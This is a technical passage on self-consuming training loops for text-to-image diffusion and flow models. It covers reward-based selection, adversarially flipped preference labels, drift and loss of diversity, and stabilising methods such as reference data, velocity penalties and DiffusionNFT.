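The CIFAR-10 run by Ferbach and colleagues, already described, shows this effect. Selecting images by a classifier's confidence made the class proportions drift apart. The reward was 15 times the confidence, so under their choice rule an image that the classifier is 95% sure about is 2.1 times as likely to win as one at 90%. If the classifier is usually a few points more confident about one class than another, the odds of that class grow in every round. The drift was much the same in three independent runs, so it was not an accident of sampling.

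Something similar happened in 2023 when DDPO was used to reward Stable Diffusion 1.4 for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Nearly all of the images became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward did not specify that style. The DDPO paper suggests that animals doing human activities may appear more often as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA, which described the images for the reward, may recognise simple drawings more easily. DDPO is a policy-gradient method, but both explanations would apply equally to selection, because if most of the successful images are cartoons, most of the images selected for training will be cartoons.

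### When part of the preference data is wrong

A scorer that learned from faulty human choices can reward the wrong images systematically. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study this for a platform whose rivals pay people to pick bad images. They extend the choice model of Ferbach and colleagues, letting a share $\phi$ of the choices follow a different reward $\tilde r$. With many candidates per choice, their formula for the next model implies that the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the users' true reward, changes by

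$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[e^{r}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r}\right]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\tilde r}\right]}$$

The first term can't be negative. The second is positive if the wrong choices still tend to favour good images, and the loop then keeps improving the model. If the wrong choices favour bad images strongly enough, the sum is negative and the loop makes the model worse. The two rewards have to be compared again in each round, because the variance and the covariance depend on the images the current model generates.

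Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small diffusion model. They assumed users preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, so an airplane earned 10 points and a truck 1. In each round, the diffusion model generated 50,000 images, a reward model learned from pairwise preferences, and the 25,000 images the reward model helped select became the next training set. In the attacked runs, 20% of the preference labels were reversed.

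After one round with honest labels, the average reward was 6.36. When an attacker chose a fifth of the labels to reverse, it was between 5.47 and 5.65, depending on the attack. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks canceled nearly all of the first round's gain. Over further rounds, the strongest of the attacks tracked kept lowering the reward until the model drew mostly the classes that users liked least. The same attack also lowered the reward on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

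Random reversals did less damage. The reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. This fits the odds model, since random errors favour no particular kind of image, while consistent errors favour the same kind in every round. A reward model's biases are therefore more dangerous than its noise over many rounds.

Wei and Zhang report that image quality did not degrade significantly in either the honest or the attacked runs. They base this on sample images rather than a measurement, so they could have missed a slight decline. Even so, a model's images can still look fine after it has drifted far from what people want.

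### Copying error

A model trained on its own output may get worse even without a scorer. Its images contain small errors, perhaps a faint texture in the sky or slightly soft edges, and the next model learns these and adds its own. If each round adds an error of the same size in the same direction, the total after three rounds is three times the error from one round. If the directions are random, the total is about 1.7 times as large as one round's error (the square root of three).

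Most research on this problem leaves out selection. According to Ferbach and colleagues, Alemohammad and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate catastrophic degradation in models trained only on their own output, and Bertrand and colleagues proved that a training loop can remain stable if real images make up enough of the training set. That proof covered training sets in which up to one third of the images were generated. Ferbach and colleagues extend it to larger shares for models that can fit the real data closely.

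Their result also gives a speed. Let $\lambda$ be the number of generated images per real image, and let $x$ measure how poorly the best possible version of the model fits the real data, with $x = 0$ for a perfect fit. Near that best version, the remaining error shrinks in each round by at least the factor

$$q = \frac{\lambda(1+x)}{1+\lambda(1-x)}$$

With $x = 0.1$ and equal numbers of real and generated images, $q$ is 0.58, so the error falls by about 42% per round. With four generated images per real one, it falls by only 4%, and with five, $q$ reaches 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees any decrease. A loop that trains only on its own images corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$. Then $q$ is 1 even for a model capable of a perfect fit, so nothing in the training moves the model back towards the real data after an error. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the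 new random errors that a finite training set adds each round.

Selection can either reduce or increase artifacts. It removes failures that the scorer can recognise, so melted faces and broken objects should become rarer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ferbach and colleagues, precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose over ten rounds of training on selected images, so individual images did not become less realistic by that measure. FID also rose sharply, which normally indicates worse images, but they attribute this mostly to the unequal class proportions.

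On the other hand, selection leaves fewer images to learn from. Ferbach and colleagues kept one in twenty, and a smaller set represents the distribution less accurately. Selection also can't remove a fault that every candidate shares, so a fault is easiest to remove while some candidates are still free of it. If all eight candidates are equally soft, the winner will be soft too, even if crisp edges score higher.

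Text-to-image loops probably suffer less from copying error in each round than these small models do, because they usually train a low-rank adapter briefly on top of a strong pretrained model. But they have a source of error that an unguided model lacks. As shown earlier, training only the prediction with the prompt on guided images raises the effective guidance scale. If the prediction moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the guided one in every round, the effect compounds:

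$$s_{\text{eff}} \approx s\left[1 + a(s-1)\right]^t$$

With a scale of 5 and $a = 0.05$, the effective scale is 6 after one round, 7.2 after two and 8.6 after three. Very strong guidance tends to produce harsh contrast and saturated colours, which could look exactly like a flaw that the scorer rewards. The control run on random candidates, described earlier, can separate the two explanations.

### The over-saturated images of 2023

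Fan, Watkins and colleagues compared reward-weighted training with their own reinforcement-learning method, DPOK, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a separate model for each of four short prompts, which tested colour (a green rabbit), combining two animals, counting (four wolves) and an unusual location (a dog on the moon). Both methods used ImageReward, 20,000 images per prompt and a penalty for moving away from the original model. For reward-weighted training, all 20,000 images came from the original model, while DPOK kept generating new ones as it learned.

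DPOK and reward-weighted fine-tuning both raised the ImageReward score, DPOK by more. The reward-weighted models scored lower than the DPOK models on the aesthetic predictor, which neither method had trained on, and in some cases lower than the original model. They also often produced over-saturated images. Eight people compared sets of four images from the two methods and preferred DPOK's for both quality and match with the prompt.

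Fan, Watkins and colleagues think the likely cause is the fixed training set. In their conference slides on *DPOK*, they suggest more specifically that the original model's images may not be varied or good enough to learn from, and that training may take the model too far from its starting point.

If the model trains on a fixed set of images, its new outputs are never scored, so a flaw that develops during training, such as over-saturated colours, goes unpenalised. Generating and scoring fresh candidates solves this only if the scorer gives flawed images lower scores. If it gives strong colours higher scores, each new round can select for them again.

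An experiment in the same paper suggests that the fixed set is not the whole explanation. When Fan, Watkins and colleagues removed the penalty from DPOK and trained it on the green rabbit, it also produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, even though it was continually learning from new images. That result comes from a single prompt, but it points to the scorer or excessive drift as at least part of the cause. The reward-weighted runs can't show accumulation across rounds either, since each consisted of one long round, but they do show how much damage such a round can do.

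### Checks with other scorers and with people

Detecting over-optimisation requires human ratings or a scorer that was not used in training. For selected-sample training, such checks give mixed results. DreamSync improved SDXL on ImageReward and in human ratings of detail, neither of which had guided its selection. But the votes that Ban and colleagues collected suggest that their DreamSync-style loop may have made Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures less attractive.

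The clearest decline comes from a different kind of training. Eyring and colleagues fine-tuned SANA-Sprint directly on the gradients of four scorers, which lowered its score on GenEval, a test that was not among the four. Reinforcement learning can avoid such a decline. With its penalty in place, DPOK raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 everyday prompts, while the independent aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43.

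These results don't transfer directly to RAFT or DreamSync. Best-of-n can only choose among images the model already generates, so it should take longer to find a scorer's worst mistakes than a method that follows the scorer's gradient. But from the first round, it can select for traits that the scorer overrates and ordinary images already have, such as rich colour and tidy composition.

### What inspection can catch

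RAFT lets a developer look at the selected samples before training on them, which is how Dong and colleagues traced a fall in diversity to the unwanted emoji. A fall in diversity is often a sign that selection is favouring a shared feature, and looking through the selected samples may reveal which one.

The odds model shows how thorough the inspection has to be. If inspectors find and remove a fraction $h$ of the flawed winners, the ratio falls from $\rho$ to

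$$\rho_{\text{checked}} = \rho\,(1-h)$$

Inspectors can stop a flaw with a ratio of 2 from spreading by catching half of the flawed images, but for a flaw with a ratio of 8 they must catch seven out of eight. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and it is practical for a training set of moderate size. At five seconds per image, one person could check 2,500 images, about what DreamSync keeps per round, in three and a half hours.

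Inspecting images by eye works for flaws that a person can recognise in a single picture, such as watermarks, garbled lettering or extra fingers, but it works less well for detecting changes in how often a flaw occurs. If 2% of the candidates and 4% of the winners have a flaw, an inspector would need to look at roughly 1,100 images from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A check of 100 winners would miss a flaw present in 2% of them about 13% of the time.

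A small shift in colour or brightness is even harder to spot, because each picture looks normal on its own. A better method is to use a program to compare properties such as saturation, contrast and sharpness between the winners and randomly chosen candidates for the same prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the average difference would have a standard error of less than 0.05 standard deviations. If a property has a correlation of 0.1 with the reward, a single round of best-of-8 selection moves its average by 0.14 standard deviations, so the measurement would reveal a drift too small to see.

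Looking only at the winners also doesn't show what selection removed. If a scorer marks down dark scenes, the training set will contain fewer night-time streets, even though the pictures in it look good. The random candidates help here too, since they show what the model drew before selection.

Training can introduce faults that the selected images don't have. For example, it may raise the effective guidance, making the tuned model's colours too strong even though those in the selected images were normal. So besides inspecting the selected images before training, the developer has to look at ordinary samples from the new model. These should be compared with samples from the reference model as well as the previous round's, because a change too small to notice between one round and the next may be obvious after five.

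## Keeping the loop stable: reference data, regularisation and rejected images

Without constraints, an ideal loop eventually generates only the highest-scoring images, and flaws that raise the score grow along the way. A developer can limit this drift by adding reference images to each training set or a penalty to the loss. Training on rejected images as well as winners also helps by showing the model what to avoid.

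### Mixing in reference data

Reference images can be real photographs or samples from the reference model. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop that adds them in every round. Let $\lambda$ be the number of selected images per reference image. If each model copies its training set perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \lambda\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection changes an image's probability. When users choose one of $K$ candidates, it lies between 0 and $K$.

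One theorem guarantees that the reward still rises. If the loop starts from the reference distribution, every later round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The guaranteed gain with reference data is small. In the earlier example, where half the images score 1, half score 0 and users choose among eight, one round without reference data raises the average of $e^r$ by at least 0.24. With reference data, the guaranteed increase is at most 0.035, reached at $\lambda = 0.5$, and further rounds don't increase it.

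Another theorem limits how far the model can move. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then in every round

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\left(1-\lambda(K-1)\right)$$

To see why, suppose no image is more than $M$ times as likely under the current model as under the reference distribution. Selection multiplies any image's probability by at most $K$, so after the next round the ratio is at most $(1+\lambda K M)/(1+\lambda)$. This stays at or below $M$ if $M = 1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$, and $\log M$ then bounds the divergence. The same argument applies to best-of-n with $K = n$, because best-of-n multiplies an image's probability by at most $n$.

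For eight candidates, the condition requires selected images to make up less than an eighth of the training set. With one selected image per ten reference images, the divergence cannot exceed 1.20, the value that a single round of best-of-8 produces without reference data.

Such a strong anchor greatly limits the gain in reward. Suppose single samples from the original model pass a yes-or-no check 25% of the time, the developer uses best-of-8, and the reference images are also samples from the original model. If each new model copies its training set perfectly, the pass rate approaches 100% without reference images. With reference images, it levels off at 85% if selected images make up 80% of the training set, at 62% if they make up half, and at 32% if they make up a tenth. The theorem on divergence covers only the last mixture.

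In practice, training can also be stable with less real data than the theorem requires. When Ferbach and colleagues rewarded a classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 and trained only on selected images, the class proportions grew unequal. With two real images for each selected one, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. They kept one image in twenty, so if each selected image came from a group of twenty, the theorem would have required at least 19 real images per selected one.

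Good reference images lower the reward less than ordinary samples from the original model do. For example, the captioned web images that Lee and colleagues added improved FID without lowering the average reward. Those images had their own captions rather than the prompts the loop was training on. They can stabilise the network's general abilities, but the theorems give no guarantee in this case because one would have to apply them to each prompt separately.

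### When people's preferences change with the model

A fixed scorer gives the same image the same score in every round. A developer who retrains the scorer on users' latest choices has a less stable target, because those users have been looking at the model's own pictures. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study this case. They represent an image by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and the users' taste by a vector $w_t$, and the reward is the match between the two, $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$. After each round, the taste moves a little towards the model's average output:

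$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{t+1}}\left[\varphi(x)\right]$$

When the loop trains only on selected images, any kind of image will take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the output and the users' taste. As its share of the output rises, users' taste moves towards it, and they choose it more often.

With enough reference data, the loop instead has a single stable outcome, which it approaches from any start. Wei and colleagues give a formula for it when the taste is fixed and users choose among very many candidates. If $\eta$ is the share of selected images in the training set and $\tau$ measures how sharply users prefer higher rewards, then

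$$p(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z-\eta\,e^{\tau r(x)}}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every kind of image in the reference data keeps at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of its original share, and the best-liked kinds gain the most.

However, the proof for changing tastes requires an extreme amount of reference data. $\eta$ must be smaller than $1/\left[(2+4\tau)\,e^{4\tau} + 4e^{2\tau}\right]$. At $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments, fewer than one training image in ten billion could be a selected one. The theorem shows that a single outcome is possible, but it isn't a guide to how much reference data a developer should use.

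Wei and colleagues ran 20 rounds with a flow model on CIFAR-10, selecting 5,000 of 10,000 candidates each round. Without reference data, users who initially liked airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95%, and users who initially liked cats drove the model towards cats. When 90% of each training set consisted of real images, the ten classes kept close to equal shares, whichever class users initially liked.

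That test provides little evidence about the changing tastes themselves. The outputs were similar mainly because the training sets were similar. With $\beta = 0.01$, the original taste still had a weight of 82% after 20 rounds, so the two groups of users still wanted different things.

In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output or more, although users preferred airplanes. When evenly mixed reference images made up half of the training set, all four classes ended below 8%. The researchers then chose a reference set that favoured these classes. It made up only a third of the training set, yet all four ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. For a text-to-image loop, this suggests choosing reference images for the subjects and styles that are disappearing rather than drawing them at random.

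### Penalising changes to the velocity field

A penalty in the loss can also keep a model close to the reference. The usual choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, requires the probability of a finished image. For a flow model, calculating that probability means following the image's whole path and measuring at every step how much the velocity field stretches or compresses the space around it. This is too slow for repeated training of a large network. The step-by-step substitute described earlier doesn't work with an ordinary flow sampler because that sampler adds no noise.

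Fan and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance instead. Imagine pairing every image from one model with an image from the other so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Finding the best pairing is also impractical, but a bound on the distance needs only the two models' velocities:

$$W_2^2(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}}) \le e^{2L}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_t^\theta}\left\|v_\theta(z,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(z,t)\right\|^2 dt$$

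The idea is to start both models from the same noise, which gives one possible pairing of their images, and the best pairing can't be worse than this one. The two paths separate because the models predict different directions. Once they are apart, the reference model's own directions can separate them further, at a rate limited by $L$, the fastest its velocity can change with position. The factor $e^{2L}$ allows for this growth.

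The factor can be enormous ($L = 5$ makes it about 22,000), so the bound is a poor estimate of the distance. It still shows which quantity to keep small. Fan and colleagues add it to the weighted flow loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w(x_0,c)\left\|v_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\right\|^2 + \alpha\left\|v_\theta(z_t,t,c)-v_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t,c)\right\|^2\right]$$

This requires one extra pass through the reference model for each training example. With a low-rank adapter, the developer can run that pass by switching the adapter off.

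A simple calculation illustrates the effect over several rounds. Suppose the weights average 1 and selection would shift the prediction by the same amount $d$ in every round. If $g_t$ is the total shift from the reference model, the best prediction under the penalised loss satisfies

$$g_{t+1} = \frac{g_t + d}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the shift is $d/2$ after one round and $3d/4$ after two, and it never exceeds $d$. In general, it approaches $d/\alpha$. The penalty therefore limits the total shift as well as slowing the loop, so a larger total gain requires a weaker penalty.

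The scale of the weights also affects the relative strength of the penalty. Fan and colleagues use exponential weights with an inverse temperature of 0.1 on raw CLIP scores. Without normalisation, a score of 28.69 would get a weight of about 18, so a penalty coefficient of 1 would act like one of about 0.06. Normalising the weights for each prompt stops the scorer's zero point from affecting the penalty's relative strength.

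The test with the prompt "a cat in the sky", described earlier, also included runs with the penalty. For comparison, the original Stable Diffusion 3 had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78. ReFT, a related reward-based method, came from protein design.

| Training method | CLIP score without penalty | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity without penalty | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
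| Reward weighting | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The penalty recovered 56% of the diversity that reward weighting had lost and 28% of what RAFT had lost. Surprisingly, it also raised every CLIP score. The unpenalised runs may have lost diversity so early that later rounds had little variety to select from, but this is only a guess because the experiment used a single prompt. In a test on CIFAR-10 with file size as the reward, a larger $\alpha$ kept the model closer to the reference but, as expected, lowered its final reward.

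A later paper, *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), covers more prompts. They train Stable Diffusion 3 with AC-Flow, a method that adds a network to predict the final reward from partly denoised images. They trained on CLIP scores and tested on DrawBench prompts with two other scorers.

| Model | CLIP score | Diversity | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
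|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.37 | 4.77 | 27.67 | 0.13 |
| with RAFT | 29.73 | 2.14 | 26.87 | 0.79 |
| with AC-Flow, no penalty | 30.43 | 2.49 | 27.65 | 0.91 |
| with AC-Flow and penalty | 32.93 | 2.77 | 30.59 | 1.20 |

The penalty again improved every measure, including the two scorers not used in training. But it recovered only 12% of the lost diversity, much less than before. These results are a good reason to include the penalty, but they don't show that it reliably prevents the output from narrowing.

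### Regularising the set of images

A velocity penalty acts on how the model draws, and it penalises a change in the path even when the finished images stay the same. It also can't tell whether the images for a prompt have become alike. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep the velocity penalty but add a bonus to each image's reward that depends on the other images. In its simplest version, the bonus is

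$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\left[\|x-x'\|^a\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\|x-y\|^a\right]$$

with an exponent $a$ between 0 and 2. An image gets a higher bonus if it is far from the tuned model's other images and close to the reference model's. The first term counters collapse, and the second counters drift. The distances use the generator's own compressed representation of images, so no further network is necessary, and eight reference samples per prompt are enough.

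The formula comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The bonus for an image describes how that distance would change if the model produced slightly more of that image. Passaro and colleagues derive bonuses in the same way from the Fréchet distance, which FID uses, and from DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two pictures look to people.

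The bonuses were tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), a 2026 method that, like Advantage Weighted Matching, trains on the model's own images with above-average and below-average rewards. For fairness, the models were compared at the point where each first reached a given reward. Drift in the table is the Fréchet distance from the reference model's images for the same prompts, and all tuned models have reached a GenEval score of 0.96.

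| Model | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 0.302 |
| RAM with velocity penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| with discrepancy bonus | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| with Fréchet bonus | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| with DreamSim bonus | 114.5 | 0.225 |

The discrepancy bonus gives the most reliable evidence, because the Fréchet and DreamSim bonuses resemble the measures in the table. The discrepancy bonus reduced drift by 8% and raised diversity by 13%. Even the model with the most varied images was a quarter less diverse than the original.

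Strengthening the velocity penalty could not achieve the same result. With the penalty coefficient at 2, RAM reached 0.96 in all three runs. With the coefficient at 3, it reached only 0.95, and at 4 it stayed below 0.95. On a text-rendering task, raising the coefficient from 2 to 5 reduced drift from 219 to 137 without lowering the reward reached, but roughly doubled the training time. The bonuses add 3% to 9% to the time per step.

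A developer could add the same bonus to the scores in RAFT before picking a winner, since both are single numbers for each image. Passaro and colleagues did not test this combination in their comparison. The bonus would need careful tuning, because a large one would favour odd pictures simply for being unlike the rest.

### Learning from rejected images

A training set of only selected images contains no examples of what to avoid. Suppose a prompt asks for four dogs, and all eight candidates show dogs on a sunny lawn, but only one has the right number. Training on that image reinforces the lawn and the sunshine as much as the count. With unlimited data, a perfect model would still learn the right distribution, because making the selected images more likely makes all others less likely. But a real network trained on one selected image may copy its incidental features. The seven rejected images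 have the same lawn and sunshine, so comparing them with the selected one would show that these features did not affect the selection.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, use both kinds of image with an ordinary flow loss. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Generate several images per prompt with a slowly changing copy of the model, $v_{\text{old}}$, and score them.
2. Subtract the prompt's average reward, divide by a scale factor, limit the result to between −1 and 1, and convert it to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. An average image gets $r = 0.5$.
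3. Add fresh noise to each finished image, and compute the predictions of $v_{\text{old}}$ and of the model in training, $v_\theta$.
4. Form two further predictions on opposite sides of the old one: $v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$ and $v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$.
5. Update $v_\theta$ to reduce the loss below.
6. Move the copy a little towards the trained model, discard the images and start again.

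$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[r\left\|v^+-(\epsilon-x_0)\right\|^2 + (1-r)\left\|v^--(\epsilon-x_0)\right\|^2\right]$$

With $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ is the new model's prediction and $v^-$ is that prediction reflected through the old one. Training moves $v^+$ towards good images and $v^-$ towards bad ones. Because $v^-$ is a reflection, moving it towards a bad image moves the new prediction the opposite way.

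Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best prediction at a noisy image $z$:

$$v^*(z) = v_{\text{old}}(z) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(2r-1)\left(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}}(z)\right)\mid z\right]$$

An average image has $2r-1 = 0$ and no influence on training. If good and bad images share a feature equally, such as slight softness or the strong contrast of guided samples, its effects cancel. Training on winners alone would copy that feature in every round. Using both good and bad images can't remove a flaw that all candidates share, but it stops the loop from reinforcing it.

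Negative examples can also make training unstable. Advantage Weighted Matching multiplies the loss of a poor image by a negative number, so the network can lower the total loss without limit by making its prediction for that image worse. To limit this, the method needs a penalty for departing from an earlier copy of the network. DiffusionNFT's loss can't fall below zero, because both its terms are squares with positive weights. A small $\beta$ can still make the step too large. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model moves ten times as far as at $\beta = 1$.

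Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, without guidance, and compared the result with Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps and guidance to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. The base model relies on guidance and scores 0.63 with it, so part of the rise from 0.24 makes up for the lack of guidance.

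DiffusionNFT also reports that training only on the positive images led to collapse. This seems to conflict with RAFT and DreamSync, which both improved their models by training only on selected images. The number of rounds may explain the difference. DreamSync trained on new images three times, while DiffusionNFT generates a fresh set at every iteration, so small copying errors have far more chances to build up. In a loop of a few large rounds, rejected images probably help but aren't necessary.

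Training on rejected images doesn't protect diversity, however. Passaro and colleagues compared several methods at a GenEval score of about 0.95. DiffusionNFT, which trains on rejected images, reached that score 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, but it drifted more (144 against 114) and its images were less diverse (0.109 against 0.155). Advantage Weighted Matching, which also trains on poor images, had a diversity of only 0.095. Each figure comes from a single checkpoint, but the differences are large. A method that raises the reward quickly still needs a constraint to keep it close to the original model.

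### Choices between rounds

A developer can start each round of training from the last checkpoint or from the reference model. RAFT and the DreamSync-style loop of Ban and colleagues both continue from the last checkpoint. This appears to be a habit rather than a tested choice. Restarting from the reference model undoes any damage that earlier training did to the weights, but it doesn't remove flaws in the training images.

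Restarting also limits the gain. In the running example, where training keeps 60% of a search gain of 0.20, continuing raises the average from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.86 over three rounds if both figures stay constant. A restarted model has to cover the whole distance from 0.50 to the selected samples' average each time. If it covers 60% of that distance, it reaches 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74, and it can't pass 0.80 however many rounds are run. The arithmetic is the same as for the velocity penalty, so restarting also acts as an anchor. Longer training in later rounds would raise the limit.

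Pooling winners from earlier rounds gives the network more distinct images and makes memorisation less likely, but its value for this kind of loop also seems to be untested. Old winners can also go out of date. In the continuing loop above, the first round's winners average 0.70, but after two rounds the model's ordinary samples average 0.74, so training on the old winners would lower the reward. A developer could rescore the pool and keep only images that score above the current model's average for their prompt, although an image that wins for several rounds may remain in the pool because of a scoring error.

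Averaging weights has more support because it is part of methods that work. DiffusionNFT and Passaro and colleagues' version of RAM both generate images with a running average of the trained weights, so one bad update has little immediate effect on the next training set. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each update, a lasting change in the trained model takes ten updates to reach 65% of its full effect on the sampler. With three large rounds, averaging over the last part of each round might smooth out some noise, but these methods generate new images much more often, so their results don't show how much it would help.

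Selecting images with several scorers has given mixed results. DreamSync's two scorers and Ma and colleagues' combined ranking worked well, but Ban and colleagues' four preference scorers shared a bias. Adding a scorer helps if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

Testing each round with a scorer that played no part in training is essential, but the test should also include many images for the same prompt and measure how much they differ. As Passaro and colleagues point out, ImageReward and PickScore judge each image alone, so a model that draws nearly the same picture every time can still score well. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of DiffusionNFT on several rewards and report that it improved on every benchmark they tried, including ones not used in training. But when Passaro and colleagues measured the released model's diversity, it was 0.102, about a third of the original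 model's.
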